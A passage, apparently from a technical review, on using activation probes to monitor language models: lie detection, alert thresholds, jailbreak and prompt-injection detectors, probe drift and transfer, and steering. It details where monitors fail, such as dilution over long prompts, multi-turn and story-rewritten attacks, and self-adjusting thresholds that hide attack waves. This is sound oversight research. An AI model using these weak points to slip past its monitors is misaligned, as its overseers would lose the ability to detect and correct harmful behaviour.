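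When a transcript contains enough evidence to identify a lie, a knowledgeable reader may not need the model's internals. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by models from three families. EleutherAI's entry used a small language model to work out its own answer to each question and then check the suspect model's claims. It averaged an AUROC of 0.926 over the public test sets, while the organisers' three baseline probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised EleutherAI's score to 0.945, but most of that information was the probability that the model would call its own answer honest. The team used a linear probe only for transcripts with tool use and no checkable claims. Each of the five linear probes it tested ranked lies as less deceptive than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

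Most of the lies in the contest were about facts a judge could check. EleutherAI points out that an agent on a long task can also mislead by leaving things out or distorting a report, without making a false claim. A judge weaker than the agent may not notice this, and Berger's results suggest that a probe for falsehood may miss it too.

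## Using a probe score to raise an alert

To turn a probe's scores into alerts, an operator has to choose a threshold and decide who or what responds when a score exceeds it. Whether the alerts are worth responding to depends largely on the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that the probe flags, and the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful.

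Suppose 100 of one million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. That makes 10,094 alerts, of which 0.9 per cent are right, so a reviewer would read over 100 conversations to find one harmful one. With a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the probe raises about 195 alerts, and 49 per cent are right. For a base rate $\pi$, a catch rate $r$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alerts that are right is

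$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harm is this rare, lowering the false positive rate matters far more than raising the catch rate by the last few points. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would add five correct alerts, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent would remove about 9,900 false ones.

AUROC barely reflects this difference. It is the area under a curve that plots the catch rate against the false positive rate, from 0 to 100 per cent. False positive rates below 1 per cent take up a hundredth of the curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. If we draw each probe's curve as two straight lines that meet at its one known point, the AUROC is 0.970 for the first probe and 0.975 for the second.

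Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a probe that predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out instructions planted in the data it read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the false alarm budget applied to sets of ten attempts at the same task. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the probability that it flags the task at least once is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. An operator who pays for reviews per conversation therefore has to measure false alarms per conversation.

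### Setting the threshold

The usual method is to score a set of harmless examples and choose the threshold that only a permitted share $\alpha$ of them exceed. If the operator uses the highest of $m$ harmless scores as the threshold, the chance that the actual false positive rate is above $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent requires 59 independent examples when $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, 299 when it is 1 per cent and about 30,000 when it is 0.01 per cent. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 harmless examples were available, so the procedure set no threshold.

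The examples used to set the threshold also have to resemble the prompts the detector will see in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5 per cent false positive rate on curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged 12 to 27 per cent of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged about 20 per cent. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts reduced the false alarms, but some detectors with a high AUROC then caught few attacks of particular kinds. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the catch rate separately for each kind of attack.

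Traffic keeps changing after launch, so some monitors adjust their own thresholds. A common rule is

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(a_t - \alpha)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the threshold at step $t$, $a_t$ is 1 if the monitor raised an alert and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The threshold rises after an alert and sinks slightly after each quiet step, which keeps the alert rate close to $\alpha$. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows what this costs. If all scores rise permanently by $\delta$, the monitor raises about $\delta/\eta$ extra alerts and then returns to its normal rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a rise of 2, that is about 20 extra alerts, whether the cause is a new style of harmless prompt or a lasting wave of attacks. The alert rate cannot reveal the problem, because the rule holds it on target. Regular tests with known harmful examples could.

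### One score for many tokens

A probe can score every token, but an alert usually requires one score for the whole conversation. Suppose that score is the average over all tokens, and an average above 0 raises an alert. If the 30 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and harmless tokens score −1 each, a 100-token prompt containing the request averages 0.5 and raises an alert. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.985, so the same request goes undetected.

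Taking the highest single score avoids this dilution, but one stray high-scoring token can trigger an alert, and longer prompts contain more of them. A compromise is to average the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The harmful request still scores 4, while a run with one stray token scoring 4 and nine harmless tokens averages −0.5.

Kramár and colleagues compared such designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of code. The design they selected applies an attention probe's learned weights within ten-token windows. Their MultiMax design takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

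| Method | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
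| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

The new design largely solved the problem of length. Training on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources. Conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns remained difficult to detect. The training data contained only 41 of them, so more examples might help, although a ten-token window may also be poorly suited to detecting an intention that emerges gradually. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21 per cent.

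These rates depend on how the team weighted different errors. They chose thresholds that minimised the weighted error on separate data, counting a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. When they counted it 50 times as much, the selected design flagged 0.2 per cent of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7, but missed 39 per cent of multi-turn attacks instead of 26.

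At the base rate in the example of a million conversations, a false positive rate of 0.7 per cent would produce about 7,000 false alerts, and only 1.3 per cent of all alerts would be correct. For Flash, about 3 per cent of alerts would be correct. If attacks are that rare, neither system should block users by itself.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a language model reads the 10,094 conversations that the probe flagged, and flags 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves about 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so 47 per cent are correct. The language model uses more compute than the probe, but it reads only 1 per cent of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both flag the same harmless conversations, more false alerts will remain.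 The second check also can't recover the five harmful conversations that the probe missed.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. A prompt scoring below the lower one passes, a prompt scoring above the upper one triggers an alert, and a language model judges those in between. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. The probe and Flash together had their lowest error when the probe sent Flash about 8 per cent of prompts. A combination costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise found that, for a fixed computing budget, a probe followed by a language model can beat either alone.

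*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first stage, a linear probe reads every layer and keeps a running average of its token scores, so that one spike doesn't raise a flag. Conversations that score above the probe's threshold go to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of conversations and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. So many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a second check doesn't interrupt the user. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run an earlier classifier on every conversation.

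Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, so some of the flags may have been right. If 100 conversations per million were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could have been right. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well, but they measured the agreement on jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes on harmless conversations.

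The response to an alert also has to arrive in time. A late alert is enough for suspending an account, but not for preventing an agent from deleting a file. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that runs probes on live models in two ways. An inline probe can stop a reply but may delay it, while an asynchronous probe only observes and, by default, discards data when it falls behind. If an inline probe has a time limit, the operator must also decide whether the reply stops or continues unchecked when the probe exceeds that limit. vLLM, a widely used system for running models, still generates at least one more token after a reply is stopped.

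### When the model changes

Developers often update a model without retraining its probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on them. The 2,520 tests covered different updates, layers and training samples.

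Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, rarely did much harm to the probes' performance. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 2 per cent of those tests and never dropped below 0.70, the minimum Duan set for a usable probe. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, depending on the method, and dropped below 0.70 in about 14 per cent. Probes for personal information degraded most.

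A small fall in AUROC could again accompany a large fall in the catch rate at the low false positive rates that matter for alerts. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the median catch rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

Newly trained probes recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the updated models still encoded the properties, but the direction had moved. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same texts through the old and new versions and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, so an operator would still have to check the alert threshold. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning,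 with spot checks after quantisation.

### Moving a probe to another model

A completely different model poses a harder problem, since the same position in two models' activations need not mean the same thing. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If $g(x)$ joins a model's activations for text $x$ from all its layers, the coordinate for anchor $a_i$ is

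$$R_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, a model of any size produces 300 coordinates, so a probe trained on one model's coordinates can work on another's without any labels from the second model.

Across the groups of tasks tested, transferred probes kept on average at least 85 per cent of the margin above chance (an AUROC of 0.5) that probes reached on the model they were trained on. For unsafe replies on one benchmark, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86. The share of positive cases caught at a 10 per cent false positive rate fell by more, and that rate is already far too high for detecting rare harms. Probes from other models were barely better than chance at predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a maths problem, with an AUROC of 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

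A month later, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) reported better results with a simpler method. They ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, found the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe's direction. On four tasks, the median AUROC of mean-difference probes was 0.19 higher with this method than with the all-layer anchor method. Mean-difference probes also generally transferred better than logistic regression probes, which rely more on small variations specific to the original model.

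The rotated probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of the above-chance AUROC on the main tasks about properties of the prompt. They did worse on sycophancy, where AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. About a third of that loss came from the models giving in to the user on different prompts, so the correct labels differ between them. A probe for what a model will do is therefore harder to transfer than a probe for what a user has written. Alpman and Altun advise resetting the threshold using harmless traffic from the new setting, and training a new probe instead of transferring the old one if the original labelled texts are still available.

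### What a quiet probe shows

Suppose reviewers check every alert from $N$ conversations and correctly find that none was harmful. If a fraction $\pi$ of the conversations contained some kind of harm, and the probe catches a share $r$ of that kind, the chance of this result is about $e^{-\pi r N}$. It falls below 5 per cent once $\pi r N$ exceeds 3, so with 95 per cent confidence

$$\pi \le \frac{3}{rN}$$

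For a million conversations and a catch rate of 95 per cent, the bound is about 3 harmful conversations. The selected Gemini probe caught 74 per cent of multi-turn attacks in testing, which gives a bound of about 4. The averaging probe caught less than 1 per cent of long attacks, which gives a bound of over 300, although the log of alerts would look the same. If nobody has tested the probe on a kind of harm, $r$ could be zero, and a log with no alerts then puts no upper bound on the number of harmful conversations of that kind.

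The catch rate is also uncertain. By the same arithmetic as for thresholds, catching all of 59 test attacks shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the probe catches at least 95 per cent of attacks from the same source. This bound doesn't cover attacks by people who have learned to avoid the probe, because those attacks no longer come from that source. If an overloaded monitor discards a conversation's activations, that conversation doesn't count towards $N$. The bound is even weaker for deception, because verified test sets are incomplete.

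## Why the direction that reads a concept may not control it

A probe can trigger an alert just by detecting that a model represents a danger. If the model represents the danger correctly but still gives bad advice, a developer may also want to correct the advice by adding a steering vector to the activations. Steering methods often reuse the probe's weights as this vector. But training chooses those weights to tell two groups of activations apart, and the best direction for that is usually not the direction from one group's average to the other's.

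### The best linear reader

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference between positive and negative examples. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, a table that records how much each number in the activation varies among examples of the same class, and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. A probe with weights $w$ gives the two classes average scores that are $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ apart, and within each class its scores have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good reader makes the gap large compared with the spread:

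$$d'(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes nothing, so we can hold the gap at 1 and look for the weights with the smallest variance. The minimum lies where $\Sigma w$ is proportional to $\Delta\mu$, which gives

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and no other score has a higher AUROC. Logistic regression then approaches the same direction as the amount of data grows.

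Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that each activation is two numbers. Positive examples average 1 higher than negative ones on the first neuron and the same on the second, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both neurons have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

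This direction is 42 degrees away from the mean difference.

| Weights | Gap between classes | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| (0, 1), the second neuron alone | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (1, −0.9), the best reader | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The second neuron carries no signal by itself, but most of its noise is also in the first neuron, so subtracting its activity from the first neuron's cancels the noise they share. A sound engineer can clean up a recording of someone speaking near a road in the same way, using a second microphone that picks up only the traffic. The second recording makes the speaker easier to hear, but altering it would not change what the speaker says.

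Steering with the mean difference moves the average negative activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the average positive activation. Steering with (1, −0.9) makes the same change to the first neuron but also lowers the second by 0.9, a change not associated with the concept. This leaves the first neuron 1.9 above the second. Because the two neurons normally rise and fall together, a gap that large occurs in only about 2 per cent of positive examples. Later layers will respond to the lowered neuron according to whatever they normally use it for. Someone who has only the probe can recover the direction of the mean difference by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance: $\Sigma\,(1, -0.9)^\top = (0.19, 0)^\top$.

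The algebra shows that the two directions differ, but not that the mean difference steers better. A small push $v$ changes an output by about $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the activation. If later layers computed the same weighted sum as the probe, $g$ would point along $w$, and the probe's direction would be the most efficient push. If they used only the first neuron, $g$ would point along (1, 0). The labelled examples do not determine $g$, so researchers have to steer the model and check its output.

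Researchers also have to avoid using the probe itself to judge whether steering worked. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of training probes for steering and reports 100 per cent success on four datasets. It counts steering as successful when the probe's own probability rises above 0.9999 or falls below 0.0001. Adding $\alpha w / \lVert w \rVert$ to an activation raises the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, so a large enough $\alpha$ always meets this criterion, even if the model then writes nonsense. In a separate test, a language model judged texts generated from film prompts. The RAPTOR directions produced stronger sentiment than those of one rival method, but the comparison did not include the mean-difference direction.

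### Probing and steering at a fixed side effect

Earlier studies compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

As $\lambda$ increases from small to very large values, the covariance matters less, and $w_\lambda$ moves from close to the best reader towards the mean difference. The unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average within-class variance per number in the activation.

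The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness probe had to separate true from false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and steering had to raise the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. The sentiment probe had to classify Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops by sentiment, and steering had to make words such as "great" more likely than words such as "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

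A stronger push has larger effects throughout the model, so one direction could seem more effective than another just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, and compared directions at strengths that changed those predictions equally.

At the main layer, the best probes lay between $\tau$ and $3\tau$ and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions lay between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. In 55 combinations, the ranges of near-best directions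 for probing and steering did not overlap.

For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ moved the model's preference only 21 to 64 per cent as far as the mean difference did. Near the probe end, the directions were 63 to 76 degrees away from the mean difference. With the side effect held fixed, pushes along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, too little to make up for the angle. A simple prediction, which assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference has any effect, located the best steering directions for both concepts in all three models, though it underestimated the effects in Gemma.

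Sentiment appeared to be an exception in a test where the probe used up to 120 words of each review but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better. When the probe and the steering prompt used the same text, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The directions for reading and steering still differed, so this difference is better supported than any claim about which direction steers best.

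Directions used for reading and for steering also have to be converted differently when a developer moves to another model. If a matrix $M$ converts model A's activations into model B's, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Mv$. A probe's weights are instead multiplied by the transpose of the matrix that converts B's activations into A's, because the probe was trained on A's activations. Probes converted this way kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC. Mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that loss may come from the conversion, which was less accurate on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral ones.

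### Detection scores and steering scores

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, early 2025) had already shown a split between detecting and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, and tested whether each method could detect a concept in text and whether it could make the model write about it. A language model rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores zero.

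| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

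The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered the model more than twice as well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. ReFT-r1 steered much better than either the probe or the mean difference, apparently because it was trained to produce the right output as well as to classify correctly. Prompting steered the model better than any of these methods.

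Sparse autoencoders performed poorly partly because of how people had labelled their features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with the best-matched features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but not to prompting. They also selected features by how directly they affect the output, but dropping that test made little difference. So features that detect a concept well can also control it, at least after careful selection. The comparison with LoRA is loose, because the LoRA score is for AxBench's own concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the topics that their method had matched best. Prompting also scored higher on those topics. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

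The mean difference is sometimes a poor direction for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mean difference separated the activations better than any other direction tested, but steering with it scored only 0.156 on the paper's success measure and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, scored 0.530. Averaging may have cancelled the features specific to each conflict and kept those the conflicts shared. Another setting's apparent score of 0.276 was misleading because 98.3 per cent of its outputs were repetition loops.

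### Fifty behaviours

Whether steering succeeds also depends on what the developer wants to change. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours by adding mean activation differences at layer 15. A language model scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
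|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Steering matched prompting in the top two rows, but over all trials steered replies scored 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted ones, and 49 for coherence, compared with about 88. As steering got stronger, both scores fell, while the behaviour first grew stronger and then faded.

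Bas and Novak also checked whether a larger separation between positive and negative examples predicted better steering, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045 over the 50 behaviours). This result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the example texts showed the trait.

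*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite using a clearer measure, the $d'$ defined above, taken along the mean difference. Steering worked better on behaviours with a higher $d'$ and backfired on fewer inputs. The best probe's AUROC is no substitute for this measure. In the two-neuron example, $d'$ is 2.3 for the best reader but 1 along the mean difference, so a developer who looked only at the probe would expect the steering vector to separate the groups much more cleanly than it does.

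### Hazards in patients' messages

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether steering could fix errors that might injure someone. Two models acted as triage assistants and read 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The researchers used a keyword search to judge whether each reply detected the hazard. By that measure, Steerling-8B detected 51 hazards (35 per cent) and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 (45 per cent). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent.

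The researchers tried four interventions:

- Concept steering used a feature of Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts. They reset the 20 concepts most closely associated with each hazard.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen's layer 14. Of 3,695 features associated with hazards, they set the top 20 to their average level in detected cases.
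- What the paper calls activation patching added a vector at layer 22, pointing from the average missed hazard to the average detected one.
- The "truthfulness separator vector" was the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe had scored best.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, main setting | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
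| Random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
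| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

The concept steering results cover only the cases a physician wrote for the study. The setting shown switched off the hazard concepts, which should have made detection worse, but random concepts had a similar effect. Steerling-8B's concept layer apparently had little specific influence on its answers.

Basu and colleagues suggest that editing the autoencoder's features had no effect because later layers compensated. But the edit may have been too weak, since none of the 144 results changed, even when they edited random features or doubled the edit's strength. They did not test the edit on a behaviour it was known to change.

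The separator vector at strength 10 gave the best result, a net gain of 15 detected hazards, but left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. The gain was still rising at the highest strength tested, so a higher strength might have done better. But the researchers computed the vector from the same 144 cases they tested it on, which favours the vector. They also report results only for hazardous cases. A vector that made the model flag every case as hazardous would get a perfect score on this measure, so they needed to count new false alarms among the 256 harmless cases too.

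None of the four interventions pushed along the probe's direction, and the separator vector was 60 degrees from the direction between hazardous and harmless cases. The study therefore shows that some plausible corrections failed, but it does not show that the direction the probe reads has no control over the answer.

### What the "knowledge-action gap" measures

Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate, 45 per cent of hazards, from the probe's AUROC of 98 per cent, and call the difference of 53 percentage points a gap between what the model knows and what it does. The two numbers are not comparable, because the detection rate depends on a cut-off and ignores false alarms, while AUROC covers all cut-offs and takes false alarms into account. Even a probe that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50 per cent, which would give a gap of 5 points. Accuracy can be compared directly,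 and by that measure the gap is 26 points, since the probe classified 96 per cent of the cases correctly and the model's replies 70 per cent.

Some of what remains is due to the keyword search, which recognised "contact your provider" but missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent, so Qwen had probably flagged about half of the "missed" hazards in wording that the original search did not recognise. Basu and colleagues argue that this problem does not bias the steering results, because it affects replies with and without steering equally. But they built the steering vectors from the difference between "detected" and "missed" cases, so the vectors may partly encode how advice is phrased, and some of the corrections may be changes of phrasing.

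The cases also came from two sources. Of the 200 cases that the physician wrote, 132 were hazards, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages. A classifier that used only the source, ranking every physician-written case above every real one, would have an AUROC of about 0.83. It would classify about 80 per cent of the cases correctly, more than the model's replies did under the original keyword search. The paper reports the model's detection rate separately for each source, but gives the probe's score only for all 400 cases combined.

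Even so, the source can't explain the whole score. There are 36,864 possible pairs of a hazardous and a harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranks roughly 700 of them wrongly. Even if all the mistakes were among the 8,976 pairs of two written cases, the AUROC within the written cases would be about 0.92. Only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, so by the same calculation, the AUROC for the real messages, which matter most in practice, could be as low as 0.69.

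It is still unclear how much of the information comes from the model's understanding. The probe averaged the activations over all the tokens, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer measured, where the activations contain little beyond the words themselves. A classifier that counts words might therefore do nearly as well, but Basu and colleagues did not test one.

The probe also had an advantage over the model. It learned from labelled examples what these physicians counted as a hazard, including 21 cases about privacy and 16 about taking prescriptions as directed. The model received only a general instruction to look for clinical hazards that require action. A probe can learn the physicians' standard from activations that contain the relevant facts, even if the model has never classified the facts that way. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can decode hazards from the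 activations and that the model's replies often omit them, but not that the model recognised the hazards and failed to act.

Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. That is a better use of their result than steering, but it would need testing on many more than 12 real hazards.

### Where steering works

Some directions that read a concept also control it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction associated with a language reliably changed the language in which models replied, across model families, sizes and language pairs. The direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most. Removing it did not completely erase the language, so the models also represented the language elsewhere. The probe directions for the board in Othello-GPT also give control.

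Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown", shows both the promise and the limits. They asked the models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They then steered with the mean difference between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. The table covers questions where the model's first answer was wrong and none of the six attempts was correct. An error is "uncertain" if at most two of five further attempts repeated the first answer, and "confident" if at least four did.

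| Model | More "I don't know", uncertain errors (points) | Same, random direction | More "I don't know", confident errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

Steering made the models lose only 1 to 7 per cent of their originally correct answers. The probe's direction worked about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, so reading and steering directions sometimes agree closely enough for practical purposes. But steering almost never turned a wrong answer into a right one. Where the correct answer had appeared in some of the attempts, steering produced it in 3 to 11 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for a random direction.

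Like the personality traits in Bas and Novak's study, these successes involved responses the models could already produce. They could reply in French or say "I don't know", and before any steering they declined to answer 57 to 78 per cent of the questions. Steering made such responses more likely, especially when the model was already close to producing them. It did much worse when the model had to supply particular facts, such as details of Marie Curie's life or the answer to a question it got wrong. Recognising a hazard and recommending the right action is probably one of the harder cases too, since one vector has to work for both an overdose and a breach of privacy.

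The layer also matters, because the best layer for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering it. The table shows Sadeghi and Becker's results for Llama, which has 32 layers. The steering effects are changes in log-probability or log-odds, so they are comparable only within a column. Even those comparisons are rough, because the permitted side effect differed somewhat between layers.

| Layer | Truth, AUROC | Truth, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
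|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

At layer 28, a probe still separates true from false answers almost as well as at any other layer, but pushing the activations along the mean difference between the two has almost no effect. The model has probably already used the information by then, as in the last layers of the shape-counting network. Sentiment steering still works in late layers because the test measures the next word, which the last layers determine directly. Basu and colleagues applied their separator vector at layer 23 of 28 because the probe scored best there. If steering for hazards depends on the layer in the same way as steering for truth, the vector would have been more likely to work at an earlier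 layer.

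## Probes compared with changes to training, architecture and surroundings

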